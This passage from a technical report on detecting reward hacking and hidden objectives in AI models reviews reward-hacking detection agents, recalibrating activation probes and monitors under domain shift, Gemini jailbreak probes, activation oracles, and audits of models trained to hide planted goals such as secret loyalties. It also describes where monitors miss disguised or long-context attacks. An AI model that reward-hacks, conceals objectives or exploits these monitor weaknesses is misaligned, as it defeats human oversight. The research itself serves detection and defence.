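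The test should compare hacking and honest runs of equal difficulty, as with failure predictors, because most models hacked more often in harder versions of the games. Models that hacked once almost always did so again in later games of the same series, so each series should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Researchers should also hide the name of the solution file from the detector, which could otherwise learn to look for that name.

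The rule records what an agent did but not why. Roth and colleagues note that an agent might open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. The rule would also miss an exploit that nobody planted and count the run as honest.

### An agent that investigates training records

A language-model agent can look for reward hacking without a classifier trained on examples of it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), which examines the records of a training run and reports the step at which hacking began.

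Wang and colleagues created the hacking themselves so that they would have a known answer to check against. They trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from another language model that judged its answers, and added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. If the feature is self-praise, an answer worth 0.6 with self-praise scores 1.1 and beats an answer worth 0.9 without it. The other features were particular words, blessing phrases and a specific format. They tried all four in instruction-following and health tasks, and hacking developed in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

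RHDA receives the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and total scores from each step, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and runs code to count how often the shortcut appears. It then narrows down the step at which the shortcut began to spread quickly and checks the high-scoring answers around that step. If it rejects every hypothesis, it raises no alarm.

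The table compares RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that judge each step separately. The error is the number of training steps between the onset the detector reports and the reference onset, summed over the runs in which the detector found hacking.

| Detector | Runs with hacking found | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, two underlying models | 6 of 6 | 120 and 167 |
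| Claude Code, four underlying models | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The better version of RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of its error (82 of the 120 total steps) came from one run. Hacking developed so gradually in that run that the 12 pairs of thresholds gave onsets anywhere from step 301 to step 443. RHDA's estimate was step 383. The step-by-step monitors probably did worse because an answer that praises itself can look normal on its own, and the shortcut is obvious only when compared with earlier answers.

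RHDA needed no retraining to move between instruction-following and health tasks because it forms a new hypothesis for each run. But it needs records from before the hacking began, so it can't be used on a single answer or on a finished model whose training records are missing. Each of the six runs contained exactly one planted shortcut, so the results don't give a false positive rate. Testing RHDA on the two runs without hacking would be a useful check, since a model's style can change during training for harmless reasons, and an agent searching for a shortcut might mistake that change for evidence of one.

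## Recalibrating a detector with data from the new environment

When a detector gets worse in a new environment, fixing it may take anywhere from a few hundred harmless runs to thousands of labelled ones. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound that helps explain why the fixes that need less data sometimes fail.

### A bound on the new error rate

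For any classifier h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.

- ε_T(h), the target error, is how often h is wrong in the new environment.
- ε_S(h), the source error, is how often h is wrong in the old one.
- d is the divergence between the environments. To find ½d, take two classifiers of the same type as h, compare how often they disagree with each other in each environment, and choose the pair for which the two rates differ most.
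- λ is the error of the best single classifier for both environments, adding its error rate in the old one to its error rate in the new one.

If the three terms on the right are 5%, 10% and 2%, the detector is wrong in at most 17% of cases in the new environment.

We can estimate the source error from the old labels alone, but to estimate the divergence we need unlabelled runs from both environments. Ben-David and colleagues label every old run 0 and every new run 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. But λ depends on the correct labels in the new environment, so *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it non-estimable.

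For example, suppose half the mice in a maze want cheese, which is in the top right corner, and half want water, which is in the bottom left. A detector given only each mouse's final corner learns that "top right" means "wants cheese", and is always correct. In a new maze, the cheese and water are swapped. Half the mice still end up in each corner, so the unlabelled data look the same and the divergence is zero, but the detector is now wrong about every mouse. Any rule based only on the final corner will be wrong about each corner in one of the two mazes, so λ is 1.

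If the detector's input also includes the cheese's location, λ falls to zero, because the rule "went to the cheese" is right in both mazes. However, "went to the cheese" and "went to the top right" give the same answer for every mouse in the old maze and different answers for every mouse in the new one, so ½d rises to 1. Under the bound, the detector could still be wrong every time, but a single labelled mouse from the new maze would show which of these two rules to keep.

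Making the two sets of data look alike can prevent a detector from working in both environments. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is one number. The old inputs lie between −1 and 0, the new ones lie between 1 and 2, and the positive cases are those between −½ and 1½. A classifier that uses this interval is perfect in both environments. If we add 1 to the old inputs and subtract 1 from the new ones, the two sets match perfectly, both covering the range from 0 to 1. But every value now has opposite labels in the two environments, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 1.

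*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves more generally that no method is guaranteed to succeed without labels from the new environment if either the divergence or λ may be large. This holds even under covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A popular remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. But for some pairs of problems that give a learner exactly the same data, this reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one and ruins it in the other. Unlabelled data can still help under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes cases where it provably reduces the number of labelled examples needed from the old environment.

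### Five fixes in order of cost

| Fix | Data from the new environment | Assumption | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Hundreds or thousands of harmless runs | Future harmless runs will resemble these | Positive cases that no longer score above harmless ones |
| Correct for the base rate | The new share of positive cases | Each group's scores are distributed as before | Scores that have moved |
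| Refit the output probabilities | Labelled runs of both kinds | A higher score still means a positive case is more likely | Bad ranking |
| Refit the last layer | Tens or hundreds of labelled runs | The earlier layers still carry a usable signal | A signal missing from those layers |
| Retrain fully | Often thousands of labelled runs | The labels are right and cover the cases that will occur | Inputs that contain no signal |

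The first three can repair a threshold failure but not a ranking failure.

### Resetting the threshold

Researchers reset a threshold by running the detector on harmless cases from the new environment and setting the threshold so that only the desired share of them score above it. This requires no positive cases, so it is the easiest fix when they are rare.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested recalibration on five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. These detectors look for a user's bad intentions rather than an agent's, but four of them use the model's internals, as objective detectors do. Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, a linear probe flagged between 12% and 20% of the harmless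 ones. When they reset the threshold on about 1,000 real prompts, the rate fell to between 3% and about 5%. The table shows the probe's results for four models, with detection averaged over twelve types of attack.

| Model | False positives, old threshold | Detection, old threshold | Detection, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
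| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The new threshold didn't make the probe worse at ranking prompts. The old detection rates looked good partly because the probe was raising 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as intended.

The source of the harmless prompts mattered more than their number. When Tehabsim and colleagues used equally small samples of real prompts to calibrate another detector, it still raised fewer false alarms than with the curated prompts. A new environment can also make a threshold too strict. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe to fire on 10% of general text, and it fired on 12.7% of chat instructions but only 3.8% of answers with many numbers. (These are not false positive rates, since the text had no labels.)

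### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that guarantees a false positive rate whatever the shape of the score distribution. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses it in a detector of adversarial inputs. With n harmless scores and a target rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 harmless runs and a target of 1%, k is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the next harmless run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%.

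The number of harmless runs limits how low the target can be. A 1% target requires at least 99 runs, and with 99 the threshold is the highest score among them. With fewer, k is greater than n, so the rule sets an infinite threshold and the detector never raises an alarm. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 runs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of harmless runs that researchers might have collected. With 99 runs, there is about a 5% chance that the threshold's actual false positive rate is above 3%. The guarantee covers only harmless runs, so the detector could miss every positive case without violating it.

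All of this depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new harmless runs could be shuffled together without changing any probabilities. A new environment usually breaks this assumption. In the invented example at the start of the report, a conformal threshold from environment A would fail in environment B just as the original threshold did, no matter how many runs were used to set it. *A Few Large Shifts* therefore requires harmless data from the new environment, and separate runs for setting the threshold if the researchers refit other parts of the detector.

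In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) show that changing the settings for running a model can break exchangeability, even when the task and the trained model stay the same. Their examples are temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. A company that calibrates a probe on the full model and then deploys a quantised version would need to check the threshold again.

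*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adapts conformal prediction to a new mix of familiar groups. The adapted method uses a classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to. The proof for its main algorithm requires this classifier to be multicalibrated, meaning its probabilities are right on average within many overlapping subsets of the data. In a test on detecting language-model hallucinations, both the standard and the adapted method came close to the target detection rate on average, but the standard method's rate varied more. The adapted method could help when a detector's inputs come from known simulators in changing proportions, but there is no reason to expect it to work in a simulator that none of the groups resemble.

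### How many harmless runs are enough

If the true false positive rate is p, the rate measured on n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 1% and 1,000 runs, this is 0.3 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%. Halving the standard error requires 4,000 runs.

Seeing no false alarms in 300 test runs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the probability of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a false alarm.

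These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but steps within the same run are not independent of each other. Suppose a researcher has ten runs of 100 steps each, and the alarms at any two steps in the same run have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 steps then provide only about as much information as 92 independent steps.

Small errors in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. One of Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors caught 11% of one type of attack on Llama-2 at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. A 5% false positive rate measured on 200 harmless prompts has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so two researchers following the same procedure could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether the detector catches this attack.

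Measuring a detector's detection rate requires positive cases. With 20 of them, an estimated rate of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If 1 in 1,000 runs is positive, finding 20 positives requires reviewing about 20,000 randomly chosen runs. Reviewing only the runs the detector flags takes much less work. If 7% of flagged runs are positive, about 290 of them will include 20 positives. But these are all cases the detector already catches, so reviewers won't see the cases it misses, and retraining on the flagged positives may make it more likely to keep missing the same kinds of cases.

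Twenty positive runs are still enough to detect a severe ranking failure. In environment C, where the AUROC was 0.64, an estimate from 20 positive and 1,000 harmless runs would have a standard error of about 0.07, so it would be very unlikely to be close to the original 0.98.

### When the base rate changes

The table shows results for a million runs, of which 1,000 are positive. The first column uses the detector's error rates in environment A, and the second uses its error rates in environment B before anyone resets the threshold.

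| | 75% detection, 1% false positives | 98.5% detection, 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alarms | 750 | 985 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 199,800 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 7% | 0.5% |

The lower threshold finds 235 more positive cases but raises almost 190,000 more false alarms. Someone reviewing alarms by hand would check about 14 to find a genuine one at the higher threshold and about 200 at the lower one.

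If a detector outputs probabilities, Bayes' rule can correct them for a new base rate. The correction converts each probability to odds, multiplies by the new odds of a positive case, and divides by the old odds. For example, if half the training cases were positive, the old odds are 1, and a detector output of 0.9 is odds of 9. At a new base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/999) ÷ 1 = 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. This correction keeps the order of the runs and requires only the new base rate. It assumes that positive runs and harmless runs each look the same as before, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a typical simplifying assumption in this kind of work.

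The difficulty is knowing the new base rate. In principle, the rate of alarms reveals it:

base rate = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

If a detector has a 75% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, an alarm rate of 2% implies a base rate of about 1.4%. This method is too imprecise for rare objectives. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 produces an alarm rate of 1.07%. If the true false positive rate is 1.1%, the alarm rate will be 1.17%, and a calculation that assumes 1% will give a base rate of 2.4 in 1,000, more than double the true value. A test on 1,000 harmless runs can't measure the false positive rate precisely enough to prevent this error. The base rate of a rare objective will usually have to come from a large random sample or an outside estimate.

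### Refitting the probabilities

Platt scaling replaces a detector's score s with the probability

sigmoid(a·s + b),

and fits a and b to labelled cases from the new environment. In environment A, where harmless scores average 0 and positive scores average 3, the best values with equal numbers of each are a = 3 and b = −4.5. In environment B, where every score is 1.5 higher, a stays at 3 but b becomes −9. A score of 3 therefore means a probability of 99% in A but 50% in B.

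Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so a few dozen labelled cases may be enough. It assumes that the log-odds of a positive rise in a straight line with the score. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, but it usually needs many more cases. It sorts the cases by score and averages the labels of neighbours that are in the wrong order. If six sorted cases have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Both methods also need a base-rate correction if positives are more common in the labelled cases than in the environment.

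Neither method can improve the ranking, with one exception described below. In environment C, Platt scaling would give a = 0.5 and b = −0.125. The resulting probabilities would be correct, but a run would need a score of about 9.4 to reach 99%, which would almost never happen. The exception is when positive cases consistently score lower than harmless ones, as they did for one of Kumar's deception probes on MASK. Platt scaling then gives a negative a, which reverses the order.

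In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) use a probe to score every case and send the uncertain ones to a language model that takes more compute. Because the probe's probabilities were imperfect, they send the cases with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5. This avoids refitting the probabilities and needs no labels, but it assumes that the uncertain cases are near the middle of the ranking. Half of the cases in their data were positive. If only one in 1,000 were, the median would fall among runs that are almost certainly harmless.

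### Refitting the last layer

If the detector no longer ranks cases correctly, the next easiest option is to keep most of the network and refit only its last layer. A linear probe has just one layer, so refitting it means finding a new direction in the same activations. Duhamel and colleagues did something similar with their StarCraft recogniser, which needed 160 to 200 labelled examples from a new map.

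With 40 labelled cases and 3,584 activations, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Researchers can reduce overfitting by starting from the old weights and changing them only slightly, or by fitting fewer parameters, as Yoo and Skapars did when they selected components for deception probes. Meta-learning extends the first approach by training a recogniser's starting weights so that they need little adjustment.

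Another option is to train on old and new data together. Ben-David and colleagues minimise

α × (error on new data) + (1 − α) × (error on old data).

They prove that this weighted error differs from the new environment's error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, this bound is 0.125 when the two errors are weighted equally (α = 0.5) and 0.05 when α = 0.8. But a higher α relies more on the small sample from the new environment, so the best choice depends on how many new examples there are and how different the environments are. In sentiment classification, intermediate weights worked better than using only one dataset or weighting all examples equally.

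McKenzie and colleagues found that combining old and new data also helps probes. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, such as requests for medical advice. They trained each probe on synthetic conversations, then on examples from the dataset where it would be used. Adding 32 of these examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe's AUROC. Starting from the synthetic data still helped with 256 new examples, but less. Without new examples, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, despite a mean AUROC above 0.91.

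### How many labelled examples a probe needs

The number of training examples a probe needs seems to depend heavily on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on 14 datasets. When the synthetic data resembled the test data, probes for high-stakes situations on Gemma-3-27B stopped improving much at 110 to 170 examples. Probes for harmful replies mostly needed 110 to 350, and probes for instruction-following needed at least 350.

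Checkervarty also fitted a curve to each probe's improvement:

AUROC = L + (U − L) / [1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ].

L is the starting level, U the final level, k the steepness and m the number of examples that gives half the improvement. If L = 0.5, U = 0.9, k = 1 and m = 10, the AUROC is 0.70 with 10 examples, 0.80 with 30 and 0.86 with 90. When all the training examples were of the same kind as the test cases, the median m was only between 7 and 11 for each of the three concepts. Probes for instruction-following needed more data overall because examples of one kind of failure, such as refusing without a reason, helped less with detecting other kinds, such as contradicting a document.

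A few dozen examples may be enough if they closely match the new environment, while hundreds of general ones may not be. The instruction probes trained on 590 synthetic examples, written without knowledge of the test cases, reached an average AUROC of only 0.71, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the test datasets themselves. The small numbers are somewhat optimistic, though, because Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 additional labelled conversations per concept to decide when to stop training, and someone with only ten examples wouldn't have those.

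Harmless examples are usually easier to get than positive ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positives with either an equal number of harmless examples or all the harmless ones available. Using all of them (1,750 in a spam dataset and 340 in MASK) raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra examples made almost no difference. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless emails raised AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate. So the extra harmless examples should probably come from the environment where the detector will be used.

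Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more positive examples based on the real spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because they learned to detect the language model's style.

### Retraining a monitor for an agent

None of these sample sizes comes from agents acting in an environment. The closest test is in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, where Wilhelm and Kao (2026) took an activation monitor for reward hacking in written answers and adapted it to agents in ALFWorld and WebShop. They added actions to ALFWorld that let the agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming the task was complete.

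A higher score no longer reliably meant more cheating. For Qwen, the model fine-tuned only on reward hacking had the highest average score, but a model trained on an equal mix of hacking and ordinary examples cheated much more often. A new threshold on this average couldn't fix that, because the model that cheated more had the lower score.

Wilhelm and Kao therefore trained a logistic regression to predict the agent's next action from the old score, the model's uncertainty about its next word, and context such as the previous action and whether there was an opportunity for reward hacking. The context helped predict undesirable actions in general, with the AUROC rising from 0.565 with the score alone to 0.667 with all the inputs. It did little to help detect reward hacking, for which the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.756, although adding uncertainty improved a measure more sensitive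 to rare cases.

Judging from the base rates, Wilhelm and Kao had roughly 7,300 labelled steps for Qwen, and cheating followed 184 of them. They didn't test smaller samples, so they might have needed far fewer labels. Even the version that used only the old score had a classifier fitted to ALFWorld's labels, so the results don't show how the monitor would have performed without adaptation.

More labels tend to help if they are available. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that activation probes improved substantially with larger training sets in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They also think unsupervised methods are worth exploring where there are no labels, but such methods would need some other assumption to overcome the problem of the mice that swapped corners.

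### Where the labels can come from

The quickest way to get positive cases is to give the agent a goal through instructions or fine-tuning, because researchers can then produce as many cases as they want in the new environment. But the detector may learn to recognise the instructions or the fine-tuning instead of the goal, as may have happened with Kumar's deception probes and Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor.

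Tasks with verifiable answers provide labels without anyone planting the behaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, a program checks both whether an answer passes the tests and whether the mathematics is correct, so an answer that passes but is wrong counts as a hack. Models learned to hack when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained hacks, and the behaviour came back during later reinforcement learning. Hacks that develop this way may be more realistic than those from a model trained only on hacks.

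Automatic labels can still be wrong. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* warns that a gap between the measured and the true reward is not always a hack of the intended type. A program might pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones because of an unintentional bug. If 1% of all runs are hacks and 5% of harmless runs contain such a bug, only about one in six runs labelled as hacks will be actual hacks, even if the check catches every hack.

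Human review can catch these mistakes, but it is slow. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* provides 517 human-verified synthetic runs covering 54 categories of exploit, an average of fewer than ten per category. The dataset may be large enough to test a detector overall, but not to measure its detection rate precisely for each category.

A detector refitted on planted cases therefore needs a test on natural ones, and even ten can be informative. If it catches nine, its true detection rate is probably above 60%. If it catches two, the rate is probably below 51%, and a good result on planted cases should be given little weight. In their main experiments, by contrast, Tyagi and Heimersheim hold back no positives for tuning the probe, since they assume that someone with only a handful needs them all for training. That seems reasonable when all the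 positives are natural, but when planted cases are available for training, the natural ones are probably more useful as a test.

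## Training one detector for many environments

Labelling data and refitting a detector for every new environment takes a lot of work when there are dozens of them. The alternative is to train one detector on data so varied that a new environment will probably resemble something in it. Kumar's style-varied training data and the meta-learned goal recognisers are both examples of this approach. But the most common way of testing such detectors can make them look far more general than they are.

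### Why a random split overstates transfer

Pooled training fits one detector to labelled data from several environments. Researchers often test the detector with a random split, in which they shuffle the pooled cases, train on most of them and test on the rest. The training data then includes cases from every test environment.

Suppose a pool contains runs from ten simulators, and every run contains a reward hack in five of them and is honest in the other five. A detector that only recognises the simulator, perhaps from the wording of its error messages, would label every test run from these ten correctly, but its labels in an eleventh would be guesses. To expose this problem, researchers leave out one environment at a time, training on nine simulators and testing on the tenth, until they have tested on all ten.

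*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two tests using linear probes that detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails. It used about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. For three other models, it fell by between about 0.08 and 0.17.

Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, like the simulators in the example, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on mixed datasets, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a more extreme example, a classifier that diagnosed pneumonia in children using only properties of the X-ray file, such as its size, and not the image itself. Its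 balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the training pool and 0.496 on the official test set.

Part of Fomin's gap may be a threshold failure. The AUROC of 0.912 pools the scores from all the left-out datasets, so it compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If all the scores in one dataset are too high, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe perfectly ranks the prompts in the dataset it was not trained on. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset would remove this effect, but *Latent Undertow* (2026) objects that this tests the probe together with a calibrator rather than the probe alone.

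A detector's average performance on left-out datasets is also a poor predictor of its performance on a new one. In *Latent Undertow*'s test with 29 datasets, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across random splits. Fomin's probe for Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe for a small Qwen model caught none.

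Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier rely less on the source of its data. They changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One method removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Fomin suggests that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate malice, so removing them also removes some of the information about malice.

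### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The results show how well probes work under domain shift, but not whether probes can detect an agent's objectives, because these probes detect what a user wants.

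The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. It included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The tests added attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story, as well as very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Earlier kinds of probe missed most attacks in long prompts. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so like Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor, it can miss a short spike in scores. If the 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but almost −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but enough irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the attack.

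Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt sets it off 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini models that classify the prompt directly. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

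| | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
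| Highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

The window probe handled long prompts nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, so a better design was a good substitute for data from the new environment. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point. Switching from the linear probe to the best design lowered the overall error of a typical training run by 3.9 percentage points, while picking the best of 100 random starting points typically lowered it by only 0.3.

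Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks in them and over 40% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data, and that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data that differed from the test data, so some of the errors may be threshold failures rather than ranking failures. Error rates at a single threshold can't distinguish the two.

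### Asking questions about activations

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary language. An auditor could ask an oracle what a model's goal is without first collecting examples of models that have that goal.

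The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers replace the oracle's own activation h with

h + |h| · v/|v|,

where v is an activation from the target model and |v| is its length. If h has length 10 and v has length 400, the added vector points in the same direction as v but has length 10. The same oracle can therefore read activations of very different sizes.

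Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone they told it to adopt, based on activations from its conversations.
- Yes-or-no questions about texts from seven classification datasets.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after a passage, based on activations from the passage. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

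They then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something, although the oracles' training data contained no activations from fine-tuned models. Some of these models hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best specialised method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It also beat the specialised methods at identifying which gender a model believed its user to be.

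In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It identified the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, about as well as a method that needed tuning for each task. In three of the four tests, the oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only read the model's text. However, they sometimes performed poorly in absolute terms, such as when they got only 21% of the words right.

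Variety in the training data helped. With 400,000 examples in total, an oracle trained on all three tasks did better on most measures than one trained on only the first two, even though 60% of its examples came from the unlabelled prediction task. Training on all one million examples helped further.

Oracles can also have threshold failures. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) asked the original oracle whether a model was being sycophantic. The oracle was right only 50% of the time because it usually answered "No". But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so a new threshold would recover a useful detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such scores to test whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. It presents the two options in both orders to cancel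 out any preference for the one mentioned last.

Open-ended answers are harder to calibrate. Oracles often invent details, and according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), their stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Bauer and colleagues reduced the problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. In a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

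An oracle may also reconstruct the text behind the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. Bauer and colleagues therefore wrote new training questions that the oracle had to answer by using activations from one point in a model's reasoning to predict what the model would think later. Training on these questions made the oracle's answers more specific and produced the largest single improvement in their tests. But further training on narrow tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes. If the question is fixed and labels are available, a probe is probably still the better choice.

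### When a new model needs a new oracle

Karvonen and colleagues started each oracle as a copy of the model it would read, trained it on that model's activations, and then used it on fine-tuned versions of the model without further training. A developer with ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B could therefore use one oracle for all ten, but would need another for Llama. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU for Llama 3.3 70B. They mention earlier work in which models interpreted a different model's activations, but models explained their own computations better.

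The version of the model an oracle starts from may also matter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle fine-tuned on a concept can then fail to name that concept. This is a reason to build the oracle from the original model rather than the suspect version.

An oracle tested on some fine-tuned versions of a model can also fail on versions that were fine-tuned differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks in 61 small models, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Oracles still found the quirk much more easily after some methods than after others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training instead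 of adding it afterwards. It was generally even harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

### Finding planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams of investigators who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which extended the approach from one model to 56.

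Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a wish to make users emotionally attached. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then taught the models not to confess by having them imitate evasive answers, and for some models they also penalised confessions. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of hiding it, this produced 56 models.

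An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one additional tool. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied openings | 53.2% |
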